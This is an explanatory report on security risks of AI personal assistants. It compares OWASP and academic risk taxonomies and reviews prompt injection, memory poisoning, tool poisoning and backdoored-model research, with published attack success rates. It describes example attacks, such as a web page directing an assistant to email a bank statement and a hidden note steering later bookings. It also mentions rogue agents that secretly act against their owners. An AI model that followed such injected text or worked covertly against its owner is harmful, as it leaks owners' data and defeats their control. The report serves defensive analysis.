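The recent figures come from coding agents. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, analysed a week of command-line sessions with Amazon's coding agent Kiro. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of its tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of the requests, so they refused about five of every 1,000 tool calls. In 13.4% of sessions, users had switched approvals off from the start. Some users apparently found the prompts annoying enough to give up the protection altogether.

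A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped paying attention, because a careful user will approve nearly all requests if nearly all are harmless. Pipeline Mag's *Claude Code Mods Can Approve Commands Before the Classifier Sees Them* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of permission prompts, much as Kiro's users did. It also quotes stronger evidence from a controlled study by Anthropic, in which human reviewers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the company's automated classifier blocked 89%.

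Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making automated review the default, and Giri and Raina were announcing a similar feature, so both had a reason to emphasise the weakness of human approval. The figures may also exaggerate the problem for personal assistants, because most people can judge a request to email a named friend more easily than a programmer can judge a long command. But programmers probably know more about what can go wrong than the average owner of a personal assistant does.

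Kiro's new feature applies the user's own rules first. A language model then reviews any action those rules do not cover. It approves actions that look routine, blocks those that look unsafe and refers unclear cases to the user. Users see fewer approval requests, and the ones they see are more likely to need a decision. But because the reviewer is also a language model, an attacker may be able to mislead it as well as the assistant.

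Approval can fail even when the software enforces it and the user reads every request, because the prompt may show the action but not the reason for it. A request to send a file to an accountant looks ordinary even if the accountant's address came from a stranger's email. The user would have to check where the address came from, which removes much of the convenience of delegating the task.

An approval may also cover more than the user intended, as with Cowork's connectors. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, in which a malicious add-on changed how an assistant used a messaging tool the user had already approved.

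Digital Applied proposes that assistants ask for approval only when an action can't be undone. This would reduce the number of prompts and focus them on payments, deletions and messages. However, it is hard to tell which actions are reversible. Opening a private document changes nothing, but if its contents then leave through a channel that needs no approval, nobody can retrieve them. Darinor would reserve human review for actions that could cause widespread damage and enforce the other limits in code. One such limit is the read-only access that dots have when working unasked, which protects connected apps from changes even if the owner never reads a prompt.

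### Whether OpenClaw creates new risks

Trend Micro concludes that OpenClaw adds no new category of risk because it considers unintended actions, data exfiltration, manipulation of the agent and exposure to unvetted components inherent to agentic AI. Customisability amplifies these risks because users can grant broad permissions and remove the protections that large providers usually include. Rapid adoption also amplifies them by making it hard for security fixes and incident response to keep up. Even a perfectly configured OpenClaw with no known vulnerabilities would still carry the basic risks, although attackers would find them harder to exploit.

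Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree in *From Assistant to Double Agent*. They tested OpenClaw and argue that personalisation "fundamentally changes the security landscape of agentic systems". They say a personalised agent works continuously across sessions, accumulates private information about its user and has powerful tools, such as those for sending messages or changing accounts. A malicious input can therefore keep affecting the agent long after it arrives and spread from one action to the next.

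The sources disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Trend Micro compares OpenClaw with ChatGPT agent, which also works in its user's accounts. Wang and colleagues compare personalised agents with agents set up for a single, isolated task. OpenClaw could carry much the same kinds of risk as ChatGPT agent, while both differ greatly from an agent that handles one task and then starts afresh.

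Personalisation differs from customisability. Muse is highly personalised because it holds its owner's data and works in their accounts, but Meta designed its isolation and security software. A new OpenClaw installation with an empty memory and one read-only account is highly customisable but hardly personalised. Strict default settings would address Trend Micro's main concern about OpenClaw, but much of Wang and colleagues' concern would still apply to any assistant that remembers its owner and can act for them.

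Their wording is more similar than their main claims suggest. Wang and colleagues also write that the three properties "significantly amplify" the consequences of a security failure. They focus on whether established attacks cause measurable harm in realistic use, and whether that harm persists, rather than on new injection techniques. They build on earlier research that classified prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning (planting harmful content in an agent's memory).

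Their definition of a successful attack makes the comparison more precise. An attack succeeds if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- **Leak:** a piece of planted private information appears in the agent's replies, its tool calls or the recorded results of those calls.
- **Unsafe action:** the agent makes a tool call that the rules of the test scenario forbid.
- **Persistence:** harm occurs after the attacker has stopped supplying malicious input.

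Trend Micro's list includes leaks and unsafe actions, under the names data exfiltration and unintended actions. It has no separate entry for persistence, but persistence describes when the harm occurs, and the harm itself could still be a leak or an unsafe action. Persistence would need a new category if risks were classified by how long an attacker keeps influence over the assistant, but not if they were classified by outcome. Trend Micro's claim therefore holds up for outcomes, because Wang and colleagues do not identify a new kind of harm.

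Neither work measures how much customisation contributes to the risk. Wang and colleagues used OpenClaw as their case study, so they can't separate the effect of personalisation from that of its other design features. Trend Micro cites incidents involving badly configured installations but does not compare attacks on the same assistant under strict and loose settings. Such a comparison would show how much of the risk comes from the owner's choices.

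Trend Micro and Wang et al. differ in substance about memory. Trend Micro includes persistent memory among the features that "do not fundamentally alter the risk profile" compared with other agentic systems, and treats it mainly as a store of private information that an attacker could steal. Wang et al. also treat it as a way for an attacker to influence later sessions. Their argument is stronger because a planted note may remain in the assistant's memory until someone finds and deletes it, even if the owner discovers the attack, disconnects the mailbox and tightens every permission. A security test that resets the assistant after each task would not detect the note's later effects.

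## How published taxonomies define the risk categories

Risk taxonomies, which are published lists of risk categories with definitions, differ on whether planting a memory in an agent, known as memory poisoning, is a separate category. OWASP's list for AI agents gives it its own entry, while a large academic survey treats it mainly as one of several ways to attack an agent. Taxonomies can also use the same name for different things, as they do with tool misuse, so anyone comparing findings about two assistants has to check which definitions the researchers used.

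### The ten OWASP categories

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is an online community, led by a nonprofit foundation, that publishes free security guidance. Its Top 10 lists have become a common baseline for security programmes, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. OWASP released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025. Each entry's code begins with ASI, after the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that produced the list.

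Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, written by a member of the OWASP list's review board, quotes OWASP's definitions of nine entries and paraphrases the definition of ASI03. The table shortens these definitions and adds an example for a personal assistant.

| Category | Definition | Example in a personal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **ASI01** Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker manipulates the agent's objectives, choice of tasks or decisions | A restaurant's web page turns a dinner booking into a search of the owner's mailbox |
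| **ASI02** Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent stays within its privileges but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way | An assistant with permission to send mail forwards a private message to a stranger |
| **ASI03** Identity and Privilege Abuse | An attacker exploits the trust and authority an agent holds to gain more access or bypass controls | An attacker uses the owner's saved logins to reach accounts unrelated to the task |
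| **ASI04** Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Agents, tools or other components from third parties are malicious or compromised, or someone alters them in transit | A skill the owner installs contains hidden instructions |
| **ASI05** Unexpected Code Execution | An attacker uses the agent's code-writing features or tools to run harmful code | An assistant with a command line runs a program that an attacker chose |
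| **ASI06** Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants malicious or misleading data in what the agent stores or retrieves, which affects its later behaviour | A note saved from a stranger's email changes a booking weeks later |
| **ASI07** Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents exchange messages without proper checks, so an attacker can intercept, fake or alter them | A fake message from another person's assistant changes a meeting |
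| **ASI08** Cascading Failures | A single fault spreads across agents and grows into system-wide harm | One assistant's mistake spreads to the other agents it works with |
| **ASI09** Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An attacker or a bad design exploits people's trust to influence their decisions or obtain sensitive information | The assistant presents a fraudulent invoice as routine, and the owner approves it |
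| **ASI10** Rogue Agents | A malicious or compromised agent departs from its intended function or authorised scope | The assistant secretly works against its owner's instructions |

ASI07 matters little to someone whose assistant never deals with other agents. ASI08's relevance is harder to judge because summaries of it differ. The definition quoted in Resilient Cyber concerns a fault that spreads across several agents. Microsoft's summary also includes tools and workflows, and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes a single agent whose mistake leads to a growing chain of actions. On the broadest reading, a personal assistant that misreads a date, books a table for the wrong day and emails the wrong details to a guest could count as a cascading failure.

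The scope of ASI10 is also unclear. Its definition covers malicious or compromised agents, but the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describes agents that show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". An assistant that ignored its owner's limits because of how its developer trained it, with no attacker involved, would fit the launch post's description but not clearly the definition.

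Neither injected instructions nor data leakage has its own entry. Injection is one of several methods under ASI01, along with deceptive tool outputs and poisoned data. Leakage appears as a possible result in the definitions of ASI02, ASI06 and ASI09.

### How OWASP compiled the list

OWASP (2025) says in its press release that over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers contributed to more than a year of research, review and refinement. An expert board that included people from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute then evaluated the list. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also mention thousands of reviewer comments.

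Many of these contributors have a commercial interest in the subject. The review board included staff from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Oracle and the security company Zenity. Katz, who co-led the list, works for the security company Tenable. Companies that sell protection for agents benefit from a long list of risks, while companies that sell the agents have a reason to keep it manageable. Wide participation probably limits the influence of any one company, but the list still doesn't measure how often each problem occurs.

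The launch post says the risks are not theoretical and names real incidents for six of the ten categories, but none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. Neither announcement gives incident counts, so ASI02's place near the top does not show that tool misuse is more common than risks listed below it, such as memory poisoning.

The list also introduces the principle of least agency, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting agents the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. It complements an older security rule, least privilege, which limits what a program can access. For example, least privilege denies an assistant that only needs to read mail permission to send it. If an assistant has that permission, least agency might still require it to wait for its owner's approval before sending.

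The two principles overlap in practice. HUMAN Security, a vendor, illustrates least agency with a price-comparison agent that doesn't need to log in and edit account details. Withholding those abilities also limits the agent's access. However, least agency mainly restricts autonomy, so an assistant could plan an entire trip and still follow the principle if it asked before each booking.

Least agency is easier to apply to a business agent with one job than to a personal assistant. A company can list the actions an invoice-processing agent needs, but the owner of a general assistant may not know in advance what they will ask it to do, so the minimum set of actions has to change from task to task.

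### The 2026 list for language-model applications

OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for applications that use large language models. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains how the 2026 edition distinguishes this list from the agentic one. The language-model list covers models used as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that take actions, call tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems. OWASP considers the lists complementary, and both apply to a personal assistant.

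The language-model list covers injected instructions under Prompt Injection, its first entry, and data leakage under Sensitive Information Disclosure, its second. Excessive Agency, which concerns models with too much power to act, rose from sixth place to third.

According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, each entry in the agentic list cites the corresponding entries in the language-model list. The language-model entries on Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption (runaway use of computing resources) refer readers to the agentic list. The 2026 edition of the language-model list has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine frameworks, including the agentic list.

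OWASP reordered the entries in its LLM list, so the same number can refer to different risks. LLM06 is Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition. The agentic list appeared between the two editions, so its original references presumably use the 2025 numbers.

For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared expert opinion with incident records. OWASP (2026) says it drew on thousands of real incidents. Invicti, a security vendor, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A community vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The announcements of the agentic list don't describe a comparable check against incident records.

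Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but the incident data alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard to prevent injections, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. That is plausible, but the records may also be incomplete, because vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in products and might miss a successful injection against one person's assistant. Either way, the low count is weak evidence that injection is rare.

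The data and the vote matched fully on Sensitive Information Disclosure. This may be partly because an organisation can discover that private data has leaked without knowing whether an injection, a model's mistake or an ordinary software bug caused it.

### Attack vectors and risks in the 2026 survey

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, separate the ways an attacker can get in from the problems that may follow. They reviewed 128 papers, which included 51 attack methods and 60 defence methods. Their taxonomy has six attack vectors, which they group by how much access the attacker has when the attack takes place:

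- **External attackers** cannot interact with the agent directly, but can change material it may read or use. Their vectors are indirect prompt injection (V1), malicious data injection (V2) and tool poisoning (V3).
- **User-level attackers** control part of the input that the user gives the agent. Their vector is direct prompt injection (V4).
- **Internal attackers** can reach components inside the agent. Their vectors are model poisoning (V5) and memory poisoning (V6).

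V2 covers false or harmful data that contains no instruction. For example, an invoice might carry an attacker's bank details, and an assistant that pays it would be following its owner's request exactly. A filter that searches for hidden commands would not flag the invoice. V3 covers malicious code in a tool and instructions hidden in the tool's name or description.

Kim and colleagues then define seven risks and name the vectors that can lead to four of them.

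| Risk | Meaning | Vectors named by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** Heterogeneous untrusted interfaces | The agent takes in material through many channels that deserve different levels of trust | None specified |
| **R2** Wrong instruction following | The agent follows an attacker's instructions instead of those from its user or developer | V1 to V6 |
| **R3** Unconstrained or unsafe data flow | Data from any untrusted input can reach any output or tool call | None specified |
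| **R4** Hallucinations and model mistakes | The agent acts on false information that the model generated | None specified |
| **R5** Private data leakage | Someone gains unauthorised access to private data | V1, V2 and V6 |
| **R6** Unintended or unauthorised action and data corruption | The agent makes changes it should not make, inside its own system or outside | Commonly V1; also V3, V4 and V5 |
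| **R7** Resource drain and denial of service | The agent uses so much computing power or money that it or another system becomes unusable | V1 to V4 |

Of the seven risks, R1 is a feature of the agent's design, R2 to R4 are failures in how the model handles information, and R5 to R7 are the consequences. Kim and colleagues explain that more channels for outside text give attackers more opportunities to exploit the model, and that a failure in the model can then cause a leak, an unauthorised action or a large bill.

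The published mapping is probably incomplete. For example, it does not list tool poisoning as a route to private data leakage, although a poisoned tool description could include instructions for an assistant to send private files to an attacker. Kim and colleagues write that leakage "can result from" the three vectors they name, which does not rule out others.

Kim and colleagues also connect the risks to an agent's design. Accepting more outside data, adding persistent memory and allowing third-party tools all increase the attack surface. Letting the model choose its own sequence of steps gives attackers more opportunities to redirect it. Access to sensitive data, the ability to take actions and a complex user interface determine how bad the consequences can be. They base these connections on their analysis of the literature and do not measure how much each design choice adds to the risk.

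Memory poisoning appears on both sides of the survey's taxonomy. V6 covers an attacker who can manipulate the memory directly, which the survey considers a strong assumption. But R6 includes cases where an agent writes malicious instructions into its own memory. A stranger's email that plants a false note would therefore be a case of V1 causing R6. OWASP puts all of this under ASI06, which makes the problem easier to find, but the survey's separate categories make it clearer that an attacker may need no direct access to the memory.

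### One incident with three labels

Injected instructions, tool misuse and data leakage can all describe the same incident. Suppose an assistant searching for a restaurant reads a page that contains an attacker's instruction to forward the owner's latest bank statement. The assistant then uses its permitted mail tool to send the statement to the attacker.

The attack starts with the injected instruction, which in the survey's terms arrives by V1 and causes R2 when the model follows it. Sending the statement is tool misuse, the harmful or unauthorised use of a tool the assistant is allowed to call. The survey has no category with that name, but R6 covers the unauthorised action. The harm is data leakage (R5), in which private information reaches someone who should not have it.

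Accounts of real incidents show the same overlap. Kim and colleagues trace EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, through R1, R3 and R5, while OWASP's launch post uses it as an example of ASI01.

Each of the three can also occur alone. An injected instruction might only make the assistant repeat a search until it runs up a large bill. An assistant might delete the wrong emails because its owner's request was ambiguous, which would be tool misuse without an attacker. A flaw in the provider's software could expose stored conversations even if the assistant never called a tool.

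Adding up figures from different categories can count the same incident twice. If a study found 40 cases of injection and 30 of leakage, there could be anywhere from 40 to 70 separate incidents. Comparing the two figures would also be a poor guide to which problem deserves more attention, because some of the leaks may have happened through the injections.

Separating the labels makes it easier to choose defences. A filter on incoming pages might catch the instruction, an approval step might stop the email, and a restriction on recipients might keep the statement from reaching the attacker. The restriction would also work if the assistant had picked the wrong address by mistake, but the filter would not.

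### Two definitions of tool misuse

OWASP defines tool misuse as a case in which an agent stays within its authorised privileges but "applies a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way". Its examples are deleting valuable data, making too many calls to costly services and sending information out. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "adversarial or unsafe invocation of legitimate tool functionality", including tool calls that an attacker has manipulated to steal data or run malicious code.

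Both definitions concern legitimate tools, and neither requires an attacker. OWASP limits tool misuse to actions within the agent's privileges and has a separate category, ASI03, for gaining more access than intended. Ghosh and colleagues set no such limit. Their definition, unlike OWASP's, could cover a case in which an attacker tricked an assistant into using a legitimate tool to enter an account that its owner had never connected.

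The taxonomies also categorize code execution differently. Ghosh and colleagues give running a malicious program as an example of tool misuse, while OWASP has a separate entry for unexpected code execution.

OWASP's category is broader in other respects, because Ghosh and colleagues define eight other risks separately from tool misuse, including choosing an unsuitable tool, giving a tool incorrect values and following a needlessly long sequence of actions. If an assistant emailed a document to the wrong person because it had filled in the wrong address, they could classify this as "function call misparameterization". Under OWASP's wording, it could be tool misuse because the assistant used a permitted tool in an unintended way. A study using OWASP's definition might therefore report more tool misuse than a study of the same assistant using Ghosh and colleagues' definition.

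The two sources also treat combinations of tools differently. Microsoft's summary of ASI02 includes unsafe chaining, in which an agent combines tools harmfully. Ghosh and colleagues list tool chaining separately and rate its impact as high, but they rate the impact of tool misuse as low. That low rating is hard to reconcile with their own examples of data theft and malicious code. They work for NVIDIA and the security company Lakera and wrote the framework for organisations that deploy agents at scale. A misused tool may be a small problem for a large company with many safeguards, but a single email or payment could seriously harm an individual.

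### Palo Alto Networks' mapping of OpenClaw

In January 2026 the security vendor Palo Alto Networks published a table meant to apply OWASP's agentic list to OpenClaw. The accompanying post, *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), describes OpenClaw as open to a "full spectrum failure" on the list. But none of the ten names in the company's table matches OWASP's. The table below compares the two sets of names by number and includes the company's comment on OpenClaw.

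| No. | OWASP's name | Palo Alto Networks' label | Comment on OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent Goal Hijack | Prompt Injection (Direct & Indirect) | Follows instructions in search results, messages and skills |
| 2 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Insecure Agent Tool Invocation | Calls tools on the basis of untrusted memories |
| 3 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Excessive Agent Autonomy | Has access to files, credentials and the network without approval gates |
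| 4 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Missing Human-in-the-Loop Controls | Requires no approval for destructive operations |
| 5 | Unexpected Code Execution | Agent Memory Poisoning | Stores all memories alike, whatever their source |
| 6 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Insecure Third-Party Integrations | Runs skills with its full privileges |
| 7 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Insufficient Privilege Separation | Uses one agent both to read untrusted input and to take powerful actions |
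| 8 | Cascading Failures | Supply Chain Model Risk | Uses an outside model without checking its training data or safety |
| 9 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Unbounded Agent-to-Agent Actions | Works as a single agent, but future versions could communicate freely with others |
| 10 | Rogue Agents | Lack of Runtime Monitoring & Guardrails | Has no policy checks between retrieving a memory and calling a tool |

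The company's table and OWASP's list cover some similar subjects under different names or numbers. Memory poisoning, for example, is fifth in the company's table and sixth in OWASP's list. Other labels in the company's table describe missing defences, such as a lack of human approval, which could make tool misuse, code execution or several other problems worse but is not one of OWASP's ten risks. The company's table has no label for cascading failures, exploitation of human trust or rogue agents.

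Palo Alto Networks used OWASP's codes and names in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, from December 2025, and in its undated survival guide. The OpenClaw post uses different labels and does not explain where they came from. Anyone who cites "A05" from that post as an OWASP category will be referring to memory poisoning, while OWASP's ASI05 is unexpected code execution.

Even if its labels are accepted, the table does not show that OpenClaw fails every category on the list. The ninth entry concerns possible future versions of OpenClaw, because Palo Alto Networks considered the existing version a single agent. The eighth would apply to many assistants that rely on another company's model. The post reports no tests of the ten weaknesses. Palo Alto Networks sells Prisma AIRS, a product for securing agents, and its survival guide recommends it for every OWASP category.

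Several of the comments still usefully describe OpenClaw's design in January 2026. The post also adds persistent memory to Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Memory allows an attacker to plant, at different times, fragments that look harmless but become harmful when the assistant combines them.

### MITRE and NIST

MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains two catalogues that researchers use to classify security problems. ATLAS covers the tactics and techniques of attacks on AI systems, while the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) covers weaknesses in software and hardware generally. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) used CWE to classify 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security.

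Akhond and colleagues assigned 521 labels of 59 types, about 1.5 per report. The most common concerns were access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution. One Reddit post about a self-hosted installation received five labels because it described exposed credentials, untrusted websites and an open gateway. Two people coded each report independently and a third resolved disagreements, which makes the classification more careful than Palo Alto Networks' table. But the labels show what people reported, and the researchers did not confirm that attackers could exploit every weakness.

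Akhond and colleagues supplemented CWE with a separate layer for problems specific to agents, because conventional software categories do not always capture them cleanly. They credit ATLAS and OWASP's agentic list with highlighting such risks, including indirect prompt injection, tool misuse and memory poisoning. For example, an exposed password file fits an ordinary software category, but that category does not cover how a sentence on a web page could make an assistant open the file.

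OWASP's 2026 appendix maps the language-model list to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and to NIST AI 600-1, the framework's companion profile for generative AI. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, NIST published evaluations of agent hijacking in January 2025. The company says "agent hijacking" covers both an indirect injection and the tool misuse that follows, because the agent stays within its permissions throughout.

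## Injected instructions

An attacker's text can reach an assistant's model through the user's message, content the assistant reads, a tool's reply or the assistant's memory. The available routes depend on the attacker, since a stranger can send an email but usually can't type into the owner's chat. Wang and colleagues define four forms of prompt injection by the part of the model's input that the attacker changes.

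### The four forms

In a direct injection, the attacker controls or influences the text that the assistant receives as its user's request. This can happen in a shared channel, such as a group chat connected to OpenClaw, or when an attacker persuades the owner to paste text into the conversation. The assistant may then abandon its task, reveal private information or make a tool call its owner didn't want.

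In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, post, email or document without changing the user's request. The model receives the text through the assistant's browser, mailbox connector or file access. The assistant can then be made to do anything its permissions allow, such as forwarding mail or sharing files. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic points out that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. The same email sent to a thousand inboxes could affect every vulnerable assistant that summarises one of those inboxes.

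An attacker can also control or alter the data that a service returns to the assistant through a skill or connector. For example, someone who controls a parcel-tracking service could add an instruction to a delivery update. The assistant might respond with a harmful tool call, which could leak private information in the values it passes to the tool. This form overlaps with indirect injection, because web pages also reach the model as tool results. But avoiding suspicious websites doesn't protect an owner who has deliberately connected a service that an attacker controls.

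In memory poisoning, the attacker inserts harmful text into the assistant's long-term memory, or interferes with retrieval so that the assistant later retrieves harmful entries. Because this memory persists, the harm can occur during an innocent task, long after the attacker has stopped sending anything.

### How a poisoned memory takes effect

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an example from the security company Forcepoint. Hidden text on a web page about travel disruption names a company as the official provider of emergency bookings. When an assistant reads the page, its software extracts the hidden text along with the visible text, and the assistant stores the claim as a useful fact. A month later, an airline cancels the owner's flight, and the assistant recommends the attacker's company. A filter that checks only the web pages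 in the current task would find nothing wrong.

The effect of a planted note depends on how the assistant uses its memory. Some assistants retrieve only entries related to the current request, so a false note about travel would not affect a question about recipes. OpenClaw loads its persona, owner's profile, operating rules and long-term memory into every session, according to the research site Failure First. It also updates the memory file on its own as it works. An attacker who gets one sentence into these files could therefore influence unrelated tasks.

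Researchers presented a memory attack called MINJA at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The attacker submitted only ordinary queries and had no special access to the memory. The researchers reported that the attack planted its records more than 95% of the time and achieved its goal more than 70% of the time, on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. TechRadar cites a later paper that describes the test conditions as idealised. The attack also suits a shared assistant better than a personal one, because a stranger can't normally submit queries to someone else's assistant.

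Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, a risk score and a record of whether the user confirmed it. The score would rise if the text was meant to shape future behaviour or introduced an unfamiliar company. The software would hold any new memory that contradicted an old one until the user confirmed the new one. A plausible false claim in ordinary wording could still score low, and the confirmation requests would add to the prompts that many users already approve without reading.

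### The OpenClaw tests in *From Assistant to Double Agent*

Wang and colleagues, from Xidian University and China Unicom, measured how often injections worked on a real OpenClaw installation in three scenarios. In the first, an attacker's text appeared in simulated web pages and community posts. In the second, the attacker tried to extract or change information in OpenClaw's memory, and in the third, the attacker manipulated the replies from skills and other tools.

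For the first and third scenarios, they collected 131 skills from OpenClaw's public registry that an attacker could use to cause harm. Of these, 22 send messages, 20 export data, 18 handle money and 16 work with files or the operating system. The others manage accounts, make network requests, support software development or search social media. Most of the 131 are ordinary tools such as "Email Send", and the researchers wanted to know whether an injection could make OpenClaw use one that its task did not require.

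In each injection trial, OpenClaw received a request whose first step was unrelated to the target skill. The result of that step contained the attacker's text. The attack succeeded if OpenClaw then called the target skill. The trials used five ways of writing the injection, including a combined version, with three models from 2024: Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini.

They also tested three defences that add text to the model's input. Delimiters mark the boundaries of outside content, and the "sandwich" defence surrounds the prompt with protective text. Instruction prevention, which they used in the memory tests, adds rules against specific harmful actions. The table gives the range of success rates across the three models.

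| Attacker's aim | No defence | Delimiters | Sandwich | Instruction prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger a chosen skill, simplest injection | 34.2–46.0% | 16.1–21.5% | 10.5–14.0% | Not reported |
| Trigger a chosen skill, combined injection | 52.7–66.8% | 25.9–33.5% | 17.1–22.0% | Not reported |
| Extract short-term memory | 33.5–41.0% | 14.8–19.2% | Not reported | 11.6–15.4% |
| Extract long-term memory | 54.0–62.5% | 23.7–28.4% | Not reported | 15.2–18.6% |
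| Change short-term memory | 46.1–57.3% | 20.2–25.4% | Not reported | 13.0–16.2% |
| Change long-term memory | 60.4–71.5% | 26.0–31.2% | Not reported | 17.3–20.4% |

The defences cut every rate by about half or more, but no rate came close to zero. OpenClaw called some skill in at least 93.8% of the injection trials, with or without a defence, so the attacks mainly affected which skill it called. Counting tool calls alone would have shown little difference between a successful attack and a failed one.

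The success rate for triggering skills combines outcomes of very different severity, counting an unwanted Reddit search the same as an unwanted cryptocurrency transfer. Wang and colleagues also don't give separate rates for web content and tool replies, so readers can't tell from their results which route is more dangerous.

The attacker changed OpenClaw's memory through direct injection, so the 71.5% rate applies to someone who can already write in the user's place. It doesn't measure how often a stranger's email would have the same effect. The researchers checked OpenClaw's files to confirm that the memory had changed, but did not report how often the change caused harm in a later task.

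These rates are probably poor estimates for OpenClaw today, because the tests predate its second major version and an owner can now connect a much newer model. The tests do show that the attacks worked on a deployed assistant whose tool calls actually ran, though only inside a sandbox.

### Findings from July and August 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) reports four sets of findings from July. Only one involves prompt injection in the strict sense. The others show how an attacker can influence an assistant without planting text for it to read.

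In the injection study, researchers connected a test inbox to an agent and sent it emails from an account they controlled. The emails passed ordinary spam filters, and in more than half of cases the agent saved the attacker's instructions in its long-term memory without warning the user. This is stronger evidence about personal assistants than the memory results from Wang and colleagues, because the attacker needed only the user's email address. The Next Web does not report a response from the agent's maker.

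Manifold Security found that another extension installed alongside Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, could imitate a user's click and start one of Claude's built-in tasks, which could read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The attacker must control an installed extension, and the attack works because Claude for Chrome doesn't check that the click is real, so training a model to ignore injected text would not fix it. Manifold says that it told Anthropic in May and that the attack still worked eight releases later.

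Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the software security company Semgrep altered a freely downloadable model so that it wrote code with a hidden security hole. They needed ten training examples, about an hour and less than £75. An attacker who distributes such a model does not need to inject instructions later. This matters most to owners of self-hosted assistants, who can choose a model from an unfamiliar source.

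The security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors for ChatGPT and Claude and found that 931 changed within six weeks. Their providers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions, which influence a model's choice of tool. PromptArmor did not show that these changes were malicious, but after such a change, a connector may no longer do what the user approved.

At the Black Hat conference in August, the security company Zenity presented injection attacks on five browser assistants. Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft Edge. The attack on Claude required only one email and a request from the owner to summarize the inbox. According to Notebookcheck, Zenity took the contents of the owner's Gmail account, shared their entire Google Drive and took over their Slack, X and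 Claude accounts.

The attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. Zenity had reported the vulnerabilities to Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2025 and early 2026, but they were still unpatched when it published the details, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has an interest in dramatic results. Its demonstrations show that these attacks were possible, but they don't measure how often the attacks would succeed against ordinary users.

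### Published success rates

The largest comparison of models comes from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants tried to hijack an agent without its user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart co-wrote the paper.

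Gray Swan uses attacks from its competitions in a benchmark. The version in Anthropic's September system card has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1, the lowest rate of any model. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

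Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published these results and benefits from them. The comparison leaves out models that attackers had targeted in the competitions, which makes it fairer, because attacks tailored to those models would make them look worse. However, Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards, and the scenarios tested models rather than complete personal assistants.

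Anthropic's browser test is closer to ordinary use because Anthropic ran the models inside Claude Cowork. It placed attacks in 110 environments and allowed ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. None succeeded in auto mode, which checks incoming content for injections and separately checks the actions Claude tries to take. Anthropic says Cowork always checks for injections, even outside auto mode. Adversa AI earlier reported that these checks missed text from connectors and local files, so Anthropic may have extended them since.

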